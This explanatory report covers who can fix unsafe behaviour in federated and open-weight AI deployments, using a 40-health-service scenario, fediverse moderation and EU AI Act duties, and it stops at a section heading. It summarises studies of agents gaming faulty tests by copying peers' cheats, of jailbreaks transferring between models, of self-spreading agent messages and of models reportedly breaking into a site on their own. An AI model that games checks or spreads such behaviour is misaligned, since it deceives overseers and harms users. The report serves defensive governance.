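# Who patches unsafe behavior when AI deployments are federated and locally governed

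## Federated AI deployments and why fixes do not reach them automatically

In a federated AI deployment, several organizations run connected or related AI systems, and none of them governs all the systems. Each organization may run its own copy or variant of a model on its own machines, or it may operate AI agents (programs in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and takes in the result) that exchange messages with other people's agents. When one system behaves unsafely, no single party can correct the problem everywhere. Someone has to find out which other systems have the same problem, and someone has to make a fix, which each organization may or may not install.

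Federated AI deployment is unrelated to federated learning, a training method in which many devices or institutions train one model together without pooling their data.

Nobody appears to have measured how a safety fix spreads through a federation of AI systems. Decentralized social media, where thousands of separately run servers have had to deal with harmful content without a central authority, is much better studied. Much of the reasoning about AI federations therefore has to draw on social networks, though the comparison is only partly sound.

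### One host or many copies

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later the company began restoring an earlier version, and users did not have to install anything. A host can withdraw a model before repairing it. When OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier version was already back in place and engineers were still testing further fixes.

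OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b gets over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that OpenAI could not reverse the release. Hugging Face can take a model down, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The report also says that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas developers of open-weight models "cannot guarantee that updates will be adopted by users."

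The developer of an open-weight model also has no list of who runs it. A company that serves a model through its own interface can check who its customers are and watch for misuse. Casper and colleagues note that central monitoring is generally impossible once the weights are released, and that a model often goes through several rounds of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, before it reaches its users. Some of the people who modify models do not want them to be safer, and have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards. Even if the developer publishes a corrected version within a day, it may not know which running copies that version has replaced.

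Central control can also spread bad updates. In the GPT-4o episode, the bad update reached ChatGPT's users by the same route as the rollback. An organization with its own copy of a model receives neither until it decides to install something, so its independence keeps out bad updates as well as fixes.

Organizations have ordinary reasons for wanting their own copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues mention control over sensitive data, which never has to go to someone else's server, and the freedom to adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organizations can realistically only rent one or download one. Downloading has become more attractive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models tend to trail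 the best proprietary ones by only several months.

### Forty health services and the vocabulary of patching

Suppose that 40 public health services each run an assistant derived from one open-weight model. Only a few of the services employ an engineer.

Each service is an *operator*, the person or organization that runs a system and decides what goes onto it. Its assistant is a *node*, one independently run AI deployment in the federation. The *upstream developer* trained and released the original model, and the 40 assistants are *derivative models*, made by further training or editing.

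A *flaw* is a condition or behavior that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. One common flaw is weakness to a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should have prevented. A *patch* is any installable change that removes or reduces a flaw. It might be new weights, an adapter (a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones), an input or output filter, or a changed setting. A *coordinator* is a body that passes flaw reports and fixes between the parties without running their systems. The 40 services might have a coordinator in a health ministry or none at all.

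The 40 assistants will not all have the same flaws. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, so the services will share those. But further training can add new ones. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behavior in models that had been relatively safe. A service that trained its assistant on its own appointment letters may have introduced a flaw that no other service has.

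### Three tiers of governance

How far one organization's fix can reach depends on the governance it shares with the others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Australia's AI Safety Institute issued in August 2026. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

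Under *singular governance*, one organization governs every agent. A company whose help-desk agents pass tickets to one another can change all of them on its own. If an outside vendor runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent, so the customer may still have to wait for the vendor.

Under *federated governance*, several organizations put agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework, which they negotiate themselves or which a mediating party such as a marketplace sets. Each organization still governs only its own agents. The framework includes an agreement on matters like obligations, liability and disputes, and a technical layer of shared message formats, identity checks and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic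 control systems but is routine because both countries work within the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

In *open environments*, agents interact with unknown parties, and no central authority or shared framework establishes whom they can trust. Distrust is the default, and common rules exist only to the extent that participants voluntarily adopt them.

An organization enters a tier by choosing where to deploy, but it may not notice. For example, a company that built a service agent for human customers joins a larger system as soon as one customer has an AI agent contact it instead.

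"Federated deployment" covers more than the middle tier described by Reid and colleagues. That tier requires a framework that binds every participant, and the 40 health services may not have signed any agreement. The tiers also classify only agents that interact, so 40 assistants that never exchange a message would not count as a multi-agent system, even though they share an ancestor and probably many of the same flaws. The test still works well enough for copies, because the rules that bind two operators, if there are any, determine whether either can require the other to install a patch.

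Two limits of that analysis matter for patching. Reid and colleagues leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, such as an operator ignoring an agreed patch. They also found, in consultations with a selection of companies and startups in mid-2026, that organizations rarely connect agents to one another by design, even internally, so federations of interacting agents mostly do not exist yet. Copies of open-weight models are already widespread, though not every download becomes a running deployment.

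### How the fediverse works

The fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Each server is called an *instance* and has its own administrator and rules. (Reid and colleagues use "instance" differently, to mean a single running agent.) Most instances communicate through ActivityPub, an open protocol from the World Wide Web Consortium, and run programs built on it, such as Mastodon, which resembles X, and PeerTube, which resembles YouTube. Rozenshtein's *Moderating the Fediverse* compares the design to email, where anyone can set up a server without asking permission and still write to everyone else.

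When a user on one instance follows someone on another, the second server sends that person's new posts to the first, which stores copies. The first instance's administrator can hide or delete those copies, but the original posts and the copies on other servers remain. According to Mastodon's guide for administrators, moderation is always local and affects only "the local copy on their own server." Friedl and Morgan (2024), in *Decentralised content moderation*, add that no higher institution can ban an instance or impose a content policy on all instances.

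An administrator who objects to what another instance hosts can try to persuade its administrator with a message or a formal report, but the other administrator is free to ignore it. Mastodon's *Admin DomainBlock* documents a setting that lets an instance reject all reports from a given server. The Mastodon project has tried persuasion on a larger scale with its Server Covenant, which makes instances eligible for a listing on the project's homepage if they commit to active moderation against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. According to Rozenshtein, the covenant is not binding, and instances that do not comply remain full members of the network.

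By default, administrators take no action against other servers. Short of a full block, they can filter a server by refusing its images and other media or by "limiting" it, which hides its accounts from everyone except people who already follow them. The last resort is *defederation*, in which one server blocks all exchange with another. Mastodon's software calls this setting "suspend." It rejects all incoming data from the blocked server and removes every follow between the two, and the follows are not restored if the administrator later lifts the block. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, which sets the rules for the project's own two servers, allows suspension when the source of the problem is the other server itself and not just one account on it. People on the blocked server can still view the blocking server's posts unless the blocking server's administrator changes another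 setting.

Administrators can also pool their judgments in a *shared blocklist*, a published list of instances to block, which others can import. Mastodon shows the entries before applying them, so the importing administrator can remove some.

The best-known use of these powers concerned Gab, a social network popular on the far right. In 2019 Gab moved onto a version of Mastodon's software, largely to get around Apple's and Google's bans on its phone app. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, could not expel it: "I do not have the control." The most popular instances each refused to interact with Gab, until more than 99 percent of its users were in contact only with one another, according to Rozenshtein. Gab then cut its remaining links itself. It lost its audience on other servers but kept its own server, its users and its copy of the software.

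Decentralized networks are still subject to law. Rozenshtein gives the example of Switter, an instance for sex workers that had become the third largest on Mastodon. Its organizers closed it as the United States, Britain and Australia advanced legislation on online safety and trafficking. Lack of money constrains most instances more than law does. Friedl and Morgan describe moderation as slow, costly work that decentralized teams often have no funding for, and they add that these teams often lack the data to detect covert attacks, such as infiltration by bots.

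### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| In the fediverse | In a federated AI deployment | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Node | Close. Each runs under local rules, and no central body can change or remove it. |
| Administrator | Operator | Close in authority. An operator may understand far less of what a model will do than an administrator understands of a post. |
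| Post | Model output | Loose. A post is a single item that a moderator can delete. A flawed model can produce the same kind of harmful output again, in new words, for the next person who asks. |
| Block | Refused connection | Close where agents exchange messages. Nodes that never connect have nothing to refuse. |

Blocking another node stops content coming from it, but does not remove a flaw in model weights that a node has already copied. If one of the 40 health services discovered that its assistant gives dangerous dosing advice when a question comes in a certain form, the other 39 could refuse every connection to it that afternoon and be no safer, because their own assistants come from the same weights and would quite possibly give the same advice. The first service would have to change the model or put something in front of it, since it cannot delete the flaw the way an administrator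 deletes a post.

Some flaws spread through messages between agents. Refusing a connection works against these flaws much as a block does on a social network, so the experience of social networks applies fairly directly. For a flaw in the weights, the closer parallel is the fediverse's server software. When Gab ran an altered copy of the software Rochko had written, he was in roughly the position of an upstream developer whose model someone else has modified. He could neither change the copy nor take it back. This parallel is an inference from how the two systems are built, and no one has tested it on AI deployments.

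The two settings also differ in who notices the harm. An administrator who defederates protects local users from posts they can see and complain about. A flawed assistant first harms its own service's patients, in private conversations that the other 39 services cannot read.

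## How an unsafe behavior reaches other deployments

When one of the 40 health services finds its assistant giving dangerous dosing advice, somebody has to work out which other services have the problem and how to fix it, and both depend on the cause. If the flaw came with the original model's weights, all 40 assistants may have it. If only one odd phrasing triggers the advice, the same phrasing may also work on services that run unrelated models. The assistant could also have picked up the behavior from another organization's agent, in which case replacing its weights would not help. Or the person asking may have wanted harmful advice, failed to get it from better-protected services, and kept trying until one answered.

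### Copied and fine-tuned weights

Derivative models inherit their parent's flaws. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) has the best count of how far known-bad models spread. The researchers took 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged by January 2026 and searched for them elsewhere.

Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in the code of at least one open-source project on GitHub. They were used at 21,313 places in the code of 5,040 projects. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 public web applications. Other people had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 derivatives, which users had downloaded almost 23,000 times. Only 43 of those derivatives were flagged themselves, but a missing flag may only mean that nobody scanned the model.

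A fix can be slow to reach the models derived from an unsafe original. People had downloaded one small text classifier about 655,000 times and made 24 derivatives from it. The original came in a file format that can run hidden code on the computer that loads it. A safer format exists, but only four of the 24 derivatives had switched to it.

This is indirect evidence about unsafe behavior, because the flaws are mostly in the files. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at how 289 flagged models were used in code, and found that 237 could run harmful code when loaded and 59 had a similar problem while running. None had a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave in response to a trigger. An operator can often fix a loading flaw by converting the file, but this leaves the weights unchanged, so a model that gave bad dosing advice would still give it. If operators are this slow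 to fix a flaw that a scanner can find and a file conversion can remove, they will probably be slower to fix one that needs retraining. That is a guess based on a different kind of flaw, and nobody has done the equivalent count for behavior.

The counts could be too high or too low. A mention in code may not correspond to a running deployment, and the flagged model with the most mentions (976) is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated testing. But a lot of reuse leaves no public trace, so Nguyen and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. They reconstructed the family trees from a label in which the person uploading a model names its parent, so a health service that fine-tuned a model on its own machines and never uploaded the result would not appear in any tree.

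### Jailbreaks that carry over to unrelated models

Two models that share no weights can still fail on the same input. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes this likely in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They took 20 open-weight models from three families (Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma) and gave each 10,329 jailbreak prompts from a standard test set. They collected ten answers to every prompt, and another AI model scored how harmful and useful each answer was.

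They also measured how similar the models' internal representations were. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they recorded the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. They then scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of these prompt pairings found in both models by the number found in at least one. Because the prompts are harmless, the score does not depend on when a model refuses.

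Angell and colleagues tested 380 pairings of models and found that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, while dissimilar pairs sometimes had strong transfer and sometimes weak. A high similarity score is a good warning, but a low one does not show that an operator is safe. They then trained some models on other models' answers to harmless questions. This made each pair more similar, and jailbreaks built for the trained model worked better on the model that had supplied the answers. Two nodes can therefore come to share weaknesses through ordinary training data, without copying weights.

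In 2026 measurements, jailbreaks developed on one model transferred to others anywhere from almost never to almost always. At the high end, *ICON* (2026) reports that prompts developed on Claude 4.5 worked 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4, though prompts developed on GPT-4o worked only 67.9% of the time on Qwen-max. At the low end, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a small open model succeeded on GPT-5 in 26% of cases, compared with 24% without an attack, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under attack than without it.

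Most of the other results fall in between. *SoK* (2026), a review that compared many jailbreak methods under the same conditions, reports a best average transfer rate of about 43%. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), jailbreaks developed on a small Qwen model worked 64% of the time on a much larger Qwen model and 43% to 45% of the time on models from OpenAI and Meta. *JailBound* (2026) also started from a Qwen model and reached only 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below its results on several open models from other families.

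These percentages are not really comparable. *ICON*, for example, counted only prompts that had already jailbroken the first model, which pushes its figures up. The closed models are also more than a year old, although a health service could easily be running models that old. I would not read much into any one number, but the effect of kinship between models appears in two quite different kinds of study. When a jailbreak works on one node, it therefore makes sense for the operator to test the nodes running the same model family first, and then the rest.

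### Agents that copy other agents

An AI agent can start to misbehave without any change to the weights its developer released, because it acts on what it reads, including other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish properly, so an agent that got the incorrect test to pass had cheated.

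Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could open a file of one another's earlier submissions, each labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

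Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code went on to cheat. A rejected cheat is still a working example of how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line reporting that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance.

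The set-up closest to a federation had 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code, and did not label any code as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. Where the honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure.

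When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. An operator could therefore have removed most of the effect by starting a new conversation.

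Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model, and none involved separate organizations. Still, when two companies' agents work in the same code repository, that repository is very similar to Vaid's shared file.

The model an operator runs matters a great deal, but no one can tell from its name how it will respond to examples of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open-weight models to cheat, then showed the resulting code to models that had no such training. Given ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions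 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. When GPT-5.5 could retry after an error message, however, it cheated on 25% of the tasks it had first failed. A node running a small model can evidently change how a far stronger model behaves elsewhere.

Agents can also pass ideas to each other. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that lead an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one set-up, agents met in pairs and kept only their files, not their conversations, between meetings. Agents that stored the message in the file holding their standing instructions passed it on successfully 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. A short warning in the standing instructions made agents almost completely immune.

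Cleaning up could be harder than preventing the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once many agents carry such a message, someone would have to reset most of them at once, or the agents still carrying it would pass it back. One company can do that over a weekend, but forty services would first have to agree on when to do it.

### Agents that correct other agents

Unsafe behavior appears to spread less in real deployments than in the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, and found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea but none that clearly succeeded.

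Part of the reason may be that agents object to what other agents propose. In *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, Manik and Wang (2026) analyzed 39,026 Moltbook posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted the phrases in each post that tell readers to do something, and classed a reply as corrective if it cautioned against or discouraged what the post proposed. Each standard deviation increase in this instructing language raised the odds of a corrective reply by about 14%, with a plausible range of 4% to 24%.

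It is much less clear whether the corrections helped. In 32 threads where Manik and Wang could compare comments before and after the first correction, instructing language typically fell. But they had picked threads that contained such language before the correction, so some drop was likely anyway, and agents that received a correction did not measurably change their later posts. The phrase count also measures wording rather than harm, so a post urging agents to back up their files could score as high as one urging them to delete everything.

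Vaid's experiments are better evidence that correction can work, because they compared otherwise identical groups with and without a warning. In the 256-agent networks, cheating was 12% with warnings from the honest agents and 30% without them. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two warnings. A warning about an unlabeled cheat left 20% of agents cheating, but the same warning left 82% cheating if the automatic check had already accepted the cheat.

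### Misusers who move to the least protected node

A person who wants help with something harmful needs only one deployment to provide it. When one deployment tightens its safeguards, that person can try another, so a fix in one place may move misuse to another. The operator who made the fix sees fewer harmful requests and may reasonably conclude that the problem is over.

The idea that attackers will seek out less protected nodes is an inference from incentives, and the nearest evidence supports only part of it. *SoK* reports that several jailbreak methods worked better on the models they were transferred to than on the models they were developed on, and warns that models with weaker safeguards face a higher risk from attackers who have access to advanced models. Some nodes are therefore easier targets, but the jailbreak tests do not measure whether people look for them, or how quickly.

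The route also matters far more for some flaws than for others. Patients with an ordinary question about their tablets will ask only their own health service, so a service that corrects its assistant's dosing advice fully protects its own patients. Someone who wants to know how to poison a relative may well try other services' assistants, so a correction at one service may not stop them.

### How many nodes have to be fixed

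A behavior that passes from node to node can die out even if some operators do not act. Suppose each affected node passes the behavior to *R* others when none of them is protected. If a share *v* of nodes is immune, each affected node passes it to only *R* × (1 − *v*) others. The spread dies out when that number is below 1, which means *v* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*. More than half the nodes must be immune if *R* = 2, and more than 75% if *R* = 4, which is at least 31 of the 40 health services.

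*R* depends on how often agents meet as well as on how easily they give in. Papadopoulos and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a message spreads when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the share of meetings in which the message succeeds. At their 55% success rate, two meetings per agent would be enough, while at 17% it would take six.

Hu and colleagues estimated a closely related number for cheating in chains of coding agents, where each agent sees *k* passing solutions from the one before. Their formula is *R* = *kθ*/*u*, where *θ* is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the *k* solutions, and *u* is the chance that it produces a passing solution when it has seen none. Honest solutions lower *R* because they displace cheats from the solutions the next agent sees.

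Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the cheats came with comments justifying them. That would put the immunity threshold at 71% if immune agents solved tasks as often as the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 6.34, which would put the threshold between 31% and 84%. With the same model and tasks but no justifying comments, *R* was below 1, so rare cheats would die out without intervention.

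A reviewer placed between agents can stop cheats from spreading, as immunity does. Hu and colleagues calculate that rare cheats stop multiplying if the reviewer lets them through less than 1/*R* times as often as other passing work. For *R* = 3.40, that threshold is 29%, so even a reviewer that misses a fair number of cheats could be enough.

An outbreak can continue for a while after immunity crosses the threshold. With *R* = 4 and 80% of nodes immune, each affected node passes the behavior to 0.8 others on average, so a single case leads to a total of about five before the outbreak dies out. The calculation assumes that nodes mix at random. If the unprotected services interact mainly with one another, the behavior can keep circulating among them while the federation as a whole looks safe.

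When deployments inherit a flaw from the same model, patching one does not protect the others, because the flaw does not spread between them. If 100 organizations run copies of a flawed model and 75 fix it, the other 25 remain vulnerable. Someone who tries the copies one at a time in random order will find a vulnerable one after about four attempts on average. With 95 copies fixed, it takes about 17 attempts, and with 99 fixed, about 50. A person could make 50 attempts in an afternoon, and a script could make them much faster. Similarly, once someone posts a jailbreak publicly, people can try it on every deployment directly.

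### Telling the routes apart

An operator can learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time and asking the same question again.

| What the operator observes | Where the behavior probably came from |
|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the upstream model, with no memory and no connections, gives the same bad answer to plainly worded questions. | Inherited weights. Other derivatives are likely to have the flaw. |
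| The upstream model answers properly, but the operator's fine-tuned version does not, even with no memory and no connections. | The operator's own fine-tuning. Only models made from that version inherit it. |
| The bad answer needs a peculiar input, and the same input works on another developer's model. | A jailbreak that carries over. Nodes with unrelated models need testing too. |
| The behavior stops when the agent restarts with empty memory and no outside contact, and comes back after it reconnects. | Another agent, or a file that agents share. |
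| Attempts at misuse jump soon after another service tightens its safeguards, while the operator's own system has not changed. | Misusers moving between nodes. |

One trial of each kind is not enough, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt for this reason. The operator also has to keep the filters and settings the same, or a difference between two copies may not come from their weights.

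Reading an agent's messages is a poor substitute for disconnecting it. *Thought Virus* describes a bias that spread from one agent through a network of six after a prompt whose words were unrelated in meaning to the bias. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted. An engineer looking for a suspicious instruction could read such a prompt and find nothing wrong.

More than one row can apply. A jailbreak may work on all 40 assistants because they inherited the same weakness, and a misuser may carry it to the last unpatched one. An operator can check for most of this on its own machines. But to recognize misusers displaced from other services, it has to know when those services changed their safeguards, and its own logs do not contain that information.

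## Deciding who can fix a flaw and who must

Once an operator knows roughly where a bad answer comes from, it can work out who can fix the problem. Often that party has no legal duty to act, and whoever does have the duty may not know how to fix it.

### Six parties and their reach

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, drew up *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* after a workshop with the code-sharing company GitHub in April 2024. The document assigns 15 safety measures to four kinds of organization: those that train models, adapt them, host them, and build applications on them. Ten of the measures prevent harm, two detect it and only three respond to it. The document assigns the measure closest to a recall to model developers and hosts, with adapters in support. It leaves out application builders,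 although they often run the copies that a recall would have to reach.

For patching, it helps to distinguish six parties by separating hosts that offer downloads from hosts that run models and adding the body in charge of a shared agent platform.

The *upstream developer* knows the training data and can retrain the model, then publish corrected weights along with filters and advice. It can also slow the spread of the flawed version by no longer offering it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests publishing a safer replacement so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner. But after an open release, the developer sees little of the running copies and cannot change them.

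The *maker of a derivative* can retrain or withdraw its own version, and may be the only party that knows what went into the fine-tuning. It usually hasn't seen the original training data, so it may be able to suppress an inherited flaw without finding the cause. It also cannot fix or withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

A *model hub* such as Hugging Face can remove a model, make it harder to find, or require changes from the uploader. It has access to uploads, documentation and download counts. Partnership on AI points out that enforcement relies on logins, so a hub has more control over people who upload models than over people who download them. A hub could also review documentation before accepting an upload, though this might legally make it a publisher and would slow developers who release work in progress.

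A *hosting company* runs models on its own machines to answer customers' questions. It can swap the model, put a filter in front of it and watch for misuse, so it has nearly the same power over its customers' service as OpenAI had over GPT-4o. A company that only rents out computers usually has much less power, because the customer decides what runs on them. Some hubs also run models, so one company can be both a hub and a hosting company.

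The *operator* can change anything on its own node. It can install a patch, go back to an earlier version, stop the assistant from answering certain questions, or switch it off. It also has the conversation logs, but it cannot see other nodes or how the developer trained the base model.

The *body running a shared agent platform* controls what passes between agents. If it sets the message formats and monitors traffic, it can block messages, clean up shared files, suspend a node and ask every operator to reset its agents on the same day. It cannot change a node's weights or erase what an agent stores on its operator's machines. This is an inference from how such a platform would work, and a real platform's contract may give the body less power.

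| Party | Flaw inherited from the base model | Flaw from a local fine-tune | Jailbreak that works on many models | Behavior passed between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Can retrain and publish new weights, but not install them | Can offer advice and test tools | Can train its own models to resist | Can make later models more resistant |
| Maker of a derivative | Can rebuild on the corrected base or patch its own version | Can retrain or withdraw its version | Can retrain its version or supply a filter | Can make its version more resistant |
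| Model hub | Can remove or flag the model and its listed derivatives | Can act only if someone uploaded that version | Can post a warning | Very little |
| Hosting company | Can swap the model for all its customers | Can add a filter or stop that version if it runs there | Can filter known inputs for all its customers | Can stop or reset agents it runs |
| Operator | Can install a fix, filter answers or switch off | Can go back to the previous version | Can filter inputs on its own node | Can disconnect the agent and clear its memory |
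| Platform body | Can suspend the node | Can suspend the node | Can block the input in platform traffic | Can block messages, clean shared files and coordinate a reset |

### Knowledge and control in different hands

The upstream developer has the best chance of properly repairing an inherited flaw but cannot install the repair. The operator can install it, but may have no staff who can tell whether a problem comes from the model's weights or from a setting. The operator's logs would help the developer find the cause, but in a health service they are full of patients' private information, so the operator cannot simply send them.

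An operator may also not know that its own fine-tuning has caused a flaw. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which standard evaluations often missed such damage. An assistant could therefore get worse and still pass its operator's own checks.

Every extra stage between the developer and the patient makes it harder to say who should have acted. Casper and colleagues note that a long chain of modification gives any one party more chances to introduce harmful behavior and makes it harder to decide who is accountable.

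Switching off a system, however, takes much less knowledge than repairing it. A manager who doesn't know why an assistant recommends the wrong dose can still take it offline.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act mainly distinguishes *providers* from *deployers*. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. One organization can be both. A health service that builds an assistant from downloaded weights and offers it to patients under its own name is probably both the provider and the deployer of that assistant, though not the provider of the underlying model.

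| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model for authorities and for those who build on it | The model's provider, with an exemption for some open-source models | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, open or closed | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Have safeguards that correct misuse producing sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers of systems that can foreseeably produce it | Since December 2, 2026 |
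| Take corrective action on a high-risk system | The system's provider | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Follow the provider's instructions, monitor a high-risk system and suspend it if it poses a risk | The system's deployer | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

Providers of models that were already on the market on August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the first two duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal questions on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for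 information*.

As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose, and so covered by these rules, if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU market. The provider must then evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

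None of this obliges a developer to get a fix onto copies that other people run. The AI Office can demand corrective measures and even order a provider to withdraw a model (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But withdrawing an open-weight model would end the official downloads and leave existing copies running.

Authorities have not always been the first to receive incident reports. Gao describes a case from July 2026, shortly before the enforcement powers began, in which OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

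#### Where open release changes the duty

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from documenting it for the authorities and for the organizations that build on it. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, and must not charge for the model. Models with systemic risk are not exempt. The European Commission's reason for the exemption is that open models already offer transparency. But a health service cannot learn from published weights which failures the developer saw in testing, so the 40 services may have no right to get that information from the developer, who is best placed to give it.

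Many finished systems fall outside the Act for a similar reason. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or come under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

The Act's strongest duty to correct flaws is new and narrow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, bans systems that can foreseeably generate the sexual material described in the table unless they have adequate safeguards, including some "to correct observed or reported misuse". Under its preamble, corrections need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A provider that has published weights can do much less about reported misuse than one that runs a website. A deployer breaks this rule only by using a system for the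 purpose of making such material.

#### Modifiers

Most people who fine-tune a model take on none of the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes. A modifier that cannot find out the original figure uses a substitute threshold, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

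A health service would fall far below this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of appointment letters would therefore take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold, a third of 10²³, is nearly 70,000 times as much. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defends the threshold by saying that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that small changes should not bring the full burden. That is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of whether a change is dangerous. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently.

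A developer can use its terms to shift the duty to whoever builds on its model. If the terms explicitly exclude use in the EU and somebody builds the model into a product there anyway, that person becomes the model's provider.

#### High-risk systems

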